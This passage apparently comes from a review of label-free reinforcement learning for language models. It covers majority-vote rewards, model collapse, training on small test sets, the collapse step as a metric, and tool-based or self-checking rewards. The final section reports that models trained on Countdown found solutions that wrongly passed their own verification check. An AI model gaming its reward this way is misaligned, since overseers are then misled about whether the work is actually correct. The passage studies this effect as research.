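The paper's stated aim is to find the best checkpoint of each run, so these scores may understate how much a collapse would hurt performance in practice. Someone training on votes alone would still need some correct answers to know when to stop.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses no external labels. It accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and marks some other answers as wrong without deciding which answer is right. However, checking for strong agreement can't catch an error that most rollouts share.

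### Training on the test questions

These rewards suit small test sets, which combine limited data with a clear goal. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, using majority votes as the reward. The model's scores on that test and on AIME 2024 rose and then levelled off, whereas training on DAPO-17k ended in the usual collapse.

This also helps explain the gains Zuo and colleagues reported, since their AIME set has only 30 questions. MATH-500 is close to the size at which training on DAPO-17k became unstable, but they made only ten passes through it. The approach suits a fixed collection of questions that someone needs answered. A model may not be able to move through many small collections in turn, since each could add to the shared changes. Ding suggests training in small chunks to avoid collapse but hasn't tested it.

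### Collapse as a measurement

A model that takes longer to collapse when trained on its own votes may also gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning. He et al. define the model collapse step as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later generally gained more from training on true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as the gap between a model's success rates with one attempt and with 256.

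The test can be short because the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable under settings that speed up the collapse. Under these settings, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. The test used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for a full training run on each.

Finding the step requires an answer key, because reward accuracy compares the vote's rewards with the true ones. The paper describes the measure as needing no true answers, but this is true only of the training itself. Seven models are also a small sample, and the results on model size are mixed. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, although larger models had gained more in most of the test-time experiments.

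### Rewards from outside checks

An outside check can stop a model from reinforcing its own confident mistakes, because the model's confidence doesn't affect the result. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round when the majority alone decides, but a check with a tool can overturn it. Running a program against test cases or passing a proof to a proof checker works the same way. These checks are most useful when solutions are hard to find but easy to test.

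A study by He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models using a check that was only partly external. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the arithmetic was correct, and its verdict was the reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the model found solutions that wrongly passed its own check, but recovered and stayed above 0.5. Puzzle accuracy kept rising and ended higher than when the reward was average log probability.

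The result depended on how well the model followed the checking instructions. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version improved with only one. Self-checking would matter most on tasks where no program can check answers without error. The experiment didn't cover such tasks, since a few lines of code can check a Countdown solution.
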